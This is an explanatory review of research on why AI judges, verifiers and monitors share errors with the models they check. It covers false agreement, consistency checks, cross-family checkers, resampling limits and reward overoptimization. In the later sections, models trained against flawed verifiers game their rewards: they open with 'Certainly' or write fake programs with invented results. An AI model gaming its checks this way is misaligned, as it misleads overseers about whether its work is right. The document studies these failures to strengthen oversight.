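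A real judge can read an answer instead of just comparing it with its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. If Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate in free text as in multiple choice, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

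The bias extended to models from outside the judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Similarity rises with capability

To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues needed a score that two models don't raise just by both being right. Theirs is called CAPA:

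CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities a and b on the correct option, and each question has k options, then

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

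For two models that are each right on 60% of ten-option questions, chance agreement is about 0.38. If they agree on half the questions, their CAPA is 0.20. A CAPA of zero means they agree only as often as independent models would.

The chance formula treats every question as equally hard. Under the difficulty model, even models with nothing in common would therefore score above zero.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more alike on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. This trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, but another measure, which compares the models' full probability distributions, showed no clear trend. The models date from early 2025 or before.

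Similarity also limits how much a model gains from training on another model's labels. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues used small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to label the training data for models with 7 to 9 billion. Across 15 tasks, the small models had an average accuracy of 79.2%, while the larger models improved from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after.

Student models gained most on tasks where they were least similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this came from the teacher's higher accuracy, and controlling for the accuracy difference reduced the correlation to −0.35. The remaining link makes sense because a student learns something new from a label only if it would have answered differently. A verifier trained on another model's grades has the same limit, and may also learn that model's mistakes.

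### Is it just difficulty?

More capable models might make more similar errors simply because they get only the hard questions wrong, as in the debugging example. Goel and colleagues checked this by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the trend to any important degree.

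That check is limited because it averages over models of all abilities. A more direct test would compare models only on questions of equal difficulty, to see whether capable models are still more alike than weak ones. Kim and colleagues list unequal difficulty as a limitation of both their measure and CAPA. They add that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so better models may be more likely to choose them.

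Tieman and Markou account for attractive wrong answers. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 models in their study to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. But they still assume that all questions are equally hard when they estimate how often both models are wrong, so they remove only part of the effect of difficulty.

### Wrong labels and unlucky outcomes

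A faulty answer key can make independent models look as if they share errors. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key to a four-option test are wrong, and the models' real mistakes are independent and random. When both models are marked wrong, two models that each know 60% of the answers would give the same answer 36% of the time, close to the chance rate of a third. Two models that each know 95% would give the same answer 89% of the time, because on most of the questions where both are marked wrong, both answered correctly and the key is wrong.

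Label errors alone could therefore make accurate models look more correlated, and Kim and colleagues' agreement rate doesn't separate this effect from real shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* lists flawed questions as one possible cause of its results, and all four of its models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. Experts could show how much of the trend is real by rechecking the questions on which the best models give the same "wrong" answer.

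Labels that depend on judgement have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and counted any difference from a human's rating as an error. On average, two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If the human was too harsh on one résumé, every reasonable model would appear too generous on it, which would raise the correlation.

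Luck can also make forecasting errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads on 100 coin tosses. If an error is the difference between forecast and outcome, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and compared them with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. A fairer comparison would measure models and people on the same questions.

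Bad labels can't be the whole explanation for shared errors, since Knight and Leveson traced failures to specific mistakes in the programs' code.

### Architecture and training

Shared architecture doesn't fully explain the overlap either, because pairs of models on the HuggingFace leaderboard from different companies with different architectures still matched about three times as often as expected by chance. The extra 7.6 points for a shared architecture may have nothing to do with architecture, because many of those models are fine-tuned from the same original and so also share its training data.

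Goel and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Falcon3, a family of models that includes both a transformer, the standard design, and a version with an alternative design called Mamba. They compared both with transformers of similar size and accuracy from other developers, before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good responses. The table shows CAPA for each pair:

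| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

The paper concludes that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. I think its table is more encouraging, because replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba more than halved the similarity to both Llama and Mistral, before and after tuning. But this is a single Mamba model, and its training may also have differed from the transformer's.

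Instruction tuning had an even larger effect. It raised the similarity between the Falcon transformer and Llama about fourfold, and similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned models on the leaderboard. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar tuning data.

Tieman and Markou's results also suggest training as an explanation. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two responses became when compressed together instead of separately. The reduction is larger when the responses have similar phrasing and structure. After removing the effects of length and of which characters appeared, they compared this measure of similarity with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

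Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning predicted no reduction in shared errors once the researchers controlled for differences in writing. Similar writing may be a sign of similar training, but the study measured only the models' outputs.

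None of these studies controlled the models' training data. To measure the effect of shared data, a developer could train several models with the same architecture, some on the same text and some on separate text, and compare their errors on questions with carefully checked answers. The overlap in errors between models trained on separate text would show how much of the shared failure comes from the questions themselves.

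## How many errors stay hidden when two models agree?

An operator can investigate when a failure predictor disagrees with the base model, but nobody checks when the two agree, so any error they share gets through. In a large test from November 2026, about 9% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair, and disagreements exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Pairing models from different families barely changed the 9% figure.

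In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested for false agreements, cases where two models accept the same false claim. The models judged fixed lists of claims, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and neither model checked anything the other had written. Errors may correlate more when a verifier reads the base model's answers.

### The arithmetic of false agreement

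Consider only the false claims. The first model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second accepts a share p₂. The share that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between the two models' errors.

The formula follows from scoring each model 1 for every false claim it accepts and 0 for every one it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average product is FA. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance, which also equals r times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so substituting and solving for FA gives the formula. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

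Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims, the second accepts 5%, and r is 0.3. The first term is 0.5% and the second is about 2%, so about 2.5% of false claims pass both models. The error rates also limit the overlap, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of false claims that both models accept can't exceed the share the stricter one accepts, which is 5% here. The overlap also has a lower limit, which matters when both models accept many false claims. If each accepts 70% of false claims, at least 40% must pass both.

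Disagreement exposes a share 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂) of the better model's errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%:

| Correlation r | False claims that pass both | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

A less correlated checker isn't necessarily better. If we replace the 5% model with one that accepts 15% of false claims but whose errors correlate with the first model's at only 0.1, about 2.6% of false claims pass both, which is no improvement over the original pair.

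Checking a model against an identical copy of itself is the opposite extreme. With equal error rates and a correlation of 1, FA equals the model's own error rate, and the second opinion catches no errors. In practice, sampling adds some variation, but often not enough to expose the errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* collected 50 answers to each science question from GPT-4.1. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time.

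The formula ignores true claims, so a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score. A fair comparison requires checkers that accept the same share of claims.

### What a contradiction proves without labels

Calculating FA requires knowing which claims are false, and an operator who knew that wouldn't need a checker. But some errors can be detected without knowing the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for judgements that break a logical rule. For example, GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse over time, which is impossible for a record.

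Gorbett and colleagues apply the idea to two models at once. They pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask about each claim separately. A model can respond to such a pair in four ways:

| "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" | Result | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Right about both | No |
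| Accepts | Accepts | Wrong about "larger" | Yes |
| Rejects | Accepts | Wrong about both (a flip) | No |
| Rejects | Rejects | Wrong about "smaller" | Yes |

If one claim in a pair must be false and both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. The share of pairs where this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement and can be computed without labels.

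Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. The floor excludes the other 4 shared errors because at least one model flipped the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

When both models flip a pair, no consistency check can reveal it. An operator who doesn't know which number is larger sees both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", exactly as two correct models would if sixty-one were the larger number. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic from unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor unless the operator assumes something about which claims are true. The mushroom example showed the same problem for a single predictor. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar result for numerical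 scores, where an error shared by all evaluators shifts their average without making them disagree.

When two models disagree, by contrast, at least one must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this to two judges grading which tasks a third model completed. Its method uses the counts of agreements and disagreements to work out every logically possible combination of the judges' grading abilities. It raises an alarm only if no combination meets the operator's requirement, so it never raises a false alarm. But two judges that make identical mistakes never disagree, so they never trigger the alarm.

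The floor also depends on how often a model answers yes. A model that tends to answer no will reject both claims in many pairs, which is a contradiction but not a false agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

Someone also has to write the complements. "Some staff work nights" and "some staff don't work nights" look like opposites but can both be true, so a model that accepts both may have made no mistake. A few such pairs would invalidate the guarantee.

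### Fifteen models on five datasets

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The claims came from five datasets:

- Geometry of Truth has short factual statements.
- TruthfulQA has answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- RTE asks whether one statement follows from another.
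- IMDB has film reviews, each with a claim about whether the review is positive.

Fifteen models make 105 pairs, but two models had no IMDB results, so that dataset has only 78 pairs. In total, there are 498 combinations of pair and dataset, or cells.

The researchers got verdicts from each model in two ways. They read the probability the model gave to "Yes" after the question "Is this claim true?", with any reasoning switched off. They also trained two linear probes on its final-layer activations. The mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation for false claims from the average for true ones, much like the question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The other is a logistic regression.

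At the models' usual threshold, both text outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, but largely because the models said yes so often. The researchers therefore moved each model's threshold until its text output accepted the same share of claims as its probe. The table splits the resulting false agreement into the two terms of the formula:

| | False agreement | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation |
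|---|---|---|---|
| Text output, matched to mass-mean probe | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Mass-mean probe | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Text output, matched to logistic probe | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Logistic probe | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the middle column. The probes share fewer errors because they make fewer, and their errors are at least as correlated as those of the text outputs (0.28 for the mass-mean probe, against 0.25 for the text outputs). Disagreement exposed 43% of the better model's errors with mass-mean probes and 39% with logistic probes.

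The improvement also varied by dataset. Mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, but made no clear difference on Geometry of Truth and did slightly worse than text outputs on BoolQ. The probes had an advantage because only they were trained for the task, using labelled claims.

Two flaws in the test could have made the probes' errors look more correlated than they are. Both probes in a pair trained on the same claims, so they could have learned the same accidental patterns. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation for logistic probes by 0.043 and left false agreement unchanged. Wrong labels can also make accurate models appear to share errors, as with the faulty answer keys described earlier. But the gap in correlation between probes and text outputs was largest on Geometry of Truth, which has almost no labelling errors.

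Other kinds of checker can have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper, specialised judges. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one decision model, Jev.

### How much the floor reveals

The consistency floor works best on models that contradict themselves, and it found much less once the researchers corrected for that. This is how the false agreements on BoolQ break down:

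| Source of the verdicts | Both models contradict themselves (the floor) | One contradicts itself, one flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output, usual threshold | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Text output, matched threshold | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Mass-mean probe trained on one claim per pair | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Mass-mean probe trained on both claims | 5% | 22% | 73% |

A probe trained on both claims learns to give consistent answers, so its remaining errors are mostly consistent too. A low floor can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that they are good at avoiding contradictions.

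An operator who only wants to filter out bad claims can do better than the floor suggests, because when one model contradicts itself and the other flips, the first model's contradiction is still visible. Setting aside every pair on which either model contradicts itself would remove everything in the table except the last column, along with some correct agreements. For text outputs with matched thresholds, 29% of the false agreements on BoolQ would remain.

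Gorbett and colleagues also report what share of the answers two models agree on are false. On RTE, BoolQ and IMDB, with matched thresholds, this share ranged from 8% to 37% for a typical pair's text outputs, and the floor alone could guarantee 2% to 11%. For probes, the share ranged from 5% to 22%, and the floor could guarantee 0.5% to 5%.

These risks are high partly because half of the claims in the complement pairs are false. With a fairly accurate base model, far fewer of the claims would be false, and the risks would be lower.

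### Does a checker from another family help?

Models from different families do make less correlated errors, but in this test they accepted almost as many false claims together:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

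The comparison is slightly biased against mixed pairs. Two of the five families contain only one model each, so those models can appear only in mixed pairs, and both are less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, mixed pairs kept their advantage of about one percentage point, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models an operator picks matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

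Belonging to the same family makes a similarly small difference among newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were wrong on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, the error correlation was 0.402 within families and 0.380 across them. For two models that each get 15% of questions wrong, choosing them from different families would lower the share both get wrong from 7.4% to 7.1%. The gap was larger on an easier mix of tests, where the correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them.

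The gap was even larger in forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested models on events after their training data ended and reports an average error correlation of 0.75 between Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. But the two Qwen models have only 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the gap could reflect differences in ability as much as in family.

The best evidence for mixing families comes from verifiers that read other models' answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger within a family and largest across families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled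 their own.

The strength of the base models may explain part of that pattern. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models solved the most problems, so when a Qwen3 model checks other families, it often checks weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch and whose answers have more room to improve. Two strong models will also tend to write similar solutions. A fairer test would give one verifier the wrong answers of two equally accurate models, one from its own family and one from another.

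The type of task may also explain why Lu and colleagues found a larger benefit than Gorbett and colleagues did. Verification helped most with maths and logic problems, such as Sudoku, where checking a solution is easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the base model. Gorbett and colleagues mostly used claims that test knowledge or reading.

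A judge from another family at least avoids favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked anonymised medical answers. Judges placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it's unclear whether judges also favour other models in their family.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a second reviewer on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, in the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, and the mixed pair's 4-point lead was not statistically significant. Most of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews could therefore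 come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

In Song's counts for the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers would have jointly missed about 54. The formula for false agreement gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, even though the models come from different companies. This figure is rough because it uses the best of three Claude runs, which varied widely, and because an automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found.

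### Finding the errors both models accept

Since agreement hides errors, an operator might want to review the most suspicious claims that two models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to identify these claims from both models' activations. Among claims that both mass-mean probes accepted, it separated false claims from true ones with an average AUROC of 0.82 on datasets it had trained on. On Geometry of Truth, reviewing the riskiest 10% of agreed claims would have caught 78% of the false agreements.

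The detector doesn't seem to have learned anything specific to shared errors. A version that used only the better model's activations scored 0.012 higher. The logistic truth probes, which had only learned to tell true claims from false ones, scored higher still, at 0.90. Errors that two weak checkers share are easiest to find with a stronger checker, as is also the case when verifiers check finished answers.

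On unseen datasets, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic probes. Results varied widely between pairs of models, and in 67 of the 428 mass-mean cells the detector ranked claims worse than guessing. On Geometry of Truth, reviewing the top 10% caught 38% of false agreements, down from 78%.

A simpler method is to review the agreed claims on which the less certain of the two probes was closest to changing its verdict. Its AUROC was 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, and the researchers recommend it over a detector trained on other datasets. But the comparison favours the simpler method, because its probes had trained on labelled claims from the same dataset and the transferred detector's probes had not. When the researchers used the certainty of the models' text outputs instead, the average AUROC ranged from 0.53 on TruthfulQA to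 0.69 on IMDB, which is probably closer to what an operator without labels could expect.

Disagreement can also be measured by degree, using the probabilities the second model gives to each word of the first model's answer. Lower probabilities mean stronger disagreement. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. It should help least with shared errors, because a second model that would have made the same mistake will probably give the wrong answer a high probability.

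### Choosing by accuracy or by diversity

In the data from Gorbett and colleagues, picking the pair of models with the least correlated errors was a poor way to reduce false agreement. On Geometry of Truth, that pair's false agreement was 4.9%, while the average was 4.0% and the best pair's was 0.6%. On BoolQ, it was 12.8%, while the average was 11.4% and the best pair's was 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

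An accurate checker also guarantees a limit on hidden errors, which a diverse one does not. If the accurate checker accepts 2% of false claims, at most 2% of false claims can pass both models, however correlated their errors are.

But correlation matters more as models improve. The models in this test wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that rate even independent errors often coincide. This table applies the formula to pairs of equally accurate models, using the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with mass-mean probes within families (0.36) and across them (0.26):

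| False claims each model accepts | Both accept, if independent | Both accept, r = 0.36 | Both accept, r = 0.26 | Reduction from lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 27% |

Two models that each accept 1% of false claims would both accept a false claim 27 to 37 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nearly all of their shared errors come from correlation, so using a checker from a different family could help more than it did in this test, if the checker is just as accurate and the change still lowers correlation among very accurate models. Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem because a large panel can provide very few independent judgments, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

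Because pairs vary so much, an operator should measure false agreement on labelled claims like those the models will be used on. With 1,000 false claims and a false agreement rate of 9%, the margin of error is a little under 2 percentage points. Two models from the bottom row of the table would share only three or four errors on the same 1,000 claims, too few to tell one good pair from another.

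## What happens when a model is trained or selected against its verifier?

A verifier's catch rate is measured on a particular mix of answers, and using its verdicts to select or train a model changes that mix. Selection keeps the answers that pass, and training makes such answers more common. Both make the errors the verifier catches rarer but leave the ones it misses. In one controlled experiment, a model trained with a flawed verifier was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate one.

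### Sampling until an answer passes

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep sampling answers until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this method's accuracy has an upper limit, however much computing power is used.

Suppose each sample is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. (This false acceptance rate, f, is one minus the catch rate.) A sample ends the search with a right answer with probability pa and with a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the search continues, with probability q = 1 − pa − (1 − p)f. The chance of getting a right answer within n samples is

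pa(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = pa(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks to zero, which leaves

highest accuracy = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

This is the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are right. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. Accuracy stays below 100% unless f is zero.

Stroebl and colleagues give values for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of short programming tasks, with unit tests as the verifier. The model is right 87% of the time on the easy 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the hard 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Applying the formula to each group gives these results:

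| Samples allowed | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

A stronger model that gets 75% of the tasks right on its first try would beat this one even if sampling were free. The share of accepted programs that are right also falls as the sample limit rises, from 84% with one sample to 72% with no limit. Programs for the easy tasks pass almost at once, so the later samples go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is usually wrong.

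If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after two samples. If the harm is ten times the good, the best policy is not to use the model.

The paper's experiments fit this pattern. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed each task's original tests, then checked them with a much larger set. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut the decimals off those numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. The experiments used 2024 models on simple tasks, and the best number of samples was much higher for some models when the penalty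 was low.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar gap in maths between automatic marking and marking by hand, and the gap persisted however many samples the models drew. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, even small errors by a verifier that guides each step of an answer can build up as the answer gets longer.

### The answers with the highest scores

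A verifier that gives scores allows a stricter threshold, which can raise the ceiling. Only the ratio L = a/f matters:

highest accuracy = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

On the hard programming tasks, L is 4 and the ceiling is 37%. A threshold at which right answers are 100 times as likely to pass as wrong ones would raise the ceiling to 94% but require more samples.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that accuracy approaches the same limit whether the operator keeps raising the threshold or picks the best-scoring answer from more and more samples. That limit depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers among those with the very highest scores.

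AUROC, by contrast, averages over the whole ranking. It does determine the gain from picking the better of two samples:

gain = p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1)

Two verifiers with the same AUROC do equally well with two sampled answers per question, but their accuracy can differ widely with a thousand. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a few samples can't rule out accuracy approaching zero or 100% as the number of samples grows, unless something else is known about the verifier. In their tests on school maths problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples, and a gap appeared only with more.

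### From selection to training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a verifier or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Dorner and colleagues show that an idealised version of this training produces the same distribution of answers as sampling from the original model and selecting only the answers the verifier accepts. This holds when the verifier only accepts or rejects, and the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero.

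The verifier accepts everything such a model writes, so it catches none of the remaining errors. In the programming example, it caught 75% of errors before training. This drop doesn't require any change to the verifier or any new way for the model to get errors past it. A real training run can also end up worse than the ideal, because it doesn't have to keep the accepted answers in their original proportions, and a model that gives only wrong answers still gets a perfect score if the verifier accepts them all.

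Researchers first measured this kind of problem with reward models, which score how much a person would like a response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected or trained responses to please a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of many samples, the large model's score followed

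R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and pushing further makes the responses worse. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

More data may not raise the best achievable gain by much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 human-style comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, that rule means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The tests reweighted or selected existing responses without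 training the model that wrote them.

### Which errors do the damage

Most recent work concerns tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors on such tasks in *Checking the Checkers*. They conclude that the harm from these errors depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

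| Kind of error | Usual effect on training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Good: theory and several experiments agree on the direction, but the size of the loss varies widely |
| Systematic, but the model can't exploit it | Little change, or a gradual loss | Thin: a few studies, of quite different errors |
| Systematic, and the model can exploit it | Accuracy stalls or collapses | Good for small models on narrow tasks, weak beyond them |

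A model can still learn from a verifier that makes random errors if the verifier rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. If it rewards a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, the right answer earns a − f more on average, which equals the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Theory predicts that the model learns more slowly when this difference is positive, learns nothing when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, which the theory does not predict. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

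The clearest example of systematic errors that a model can't exploit is a set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. Wrong answer keys did more harm, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10% of the keys with a model's own mistakes and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

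In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted exploitable errors in a perfect verifier. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimals. One flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", as well as correct answers. The model learned to open with that word and then do the calculation more or less correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model trained with it learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

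Both words earned the same reward, but they were associated with different habits. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was before training and on whether answers with that habit were right more or less often than average. A common habit linked to wrong answers led to collapse. A rare one usually disappeared, because accurate rewards for other answers outweighed the reward for the habit.

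The stalling happens because many training methods, including the widely used GRPO, sample a group of answers to each question and compare each reward with the group's average. Once every answer earns a reward, none is above average, and the model has nothing to learn from. When the planted error made the verifier accept answers close to the right number, the false acceptance rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50 and learning stopped.

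A verifier with a lower error rate can even make training go worse. The researchers halved that margin by accepting near misses only above the right number, or only below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to miss in one direction.

False rejections did much less harm. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. False rejections can still do lasting damage if the model cannot avoid them, for example if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

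Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single training run or a single pair of model and judge. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks, where a verifier has to judge much more than a final answer.

### Errors that come in groups

Comparing answers within a group should average out a verifier's errors if they are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to maths questions. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.500 to 0.560. The number of independent verdicts that eight correlated ones are worth is

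8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

The correlation was close to zero when answers included units or percent signs and reached 0.685 when they included square roots. A verifier that can't parse one way of writing a root will probably misjudge every answer in the group that uses it. But correlation also arises because some questions are harder to mark than others, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes.

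Clustered errors aren't necessarily worse for training. If a verifier rejects eight right answers together, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. If it rejects only one of the eight, training pushes the model away from a right answer. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Clustering is a bigger problem for methods that correct for a known error rate, because they usually assume independent errors.

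### How a verifier's accuracy drifts

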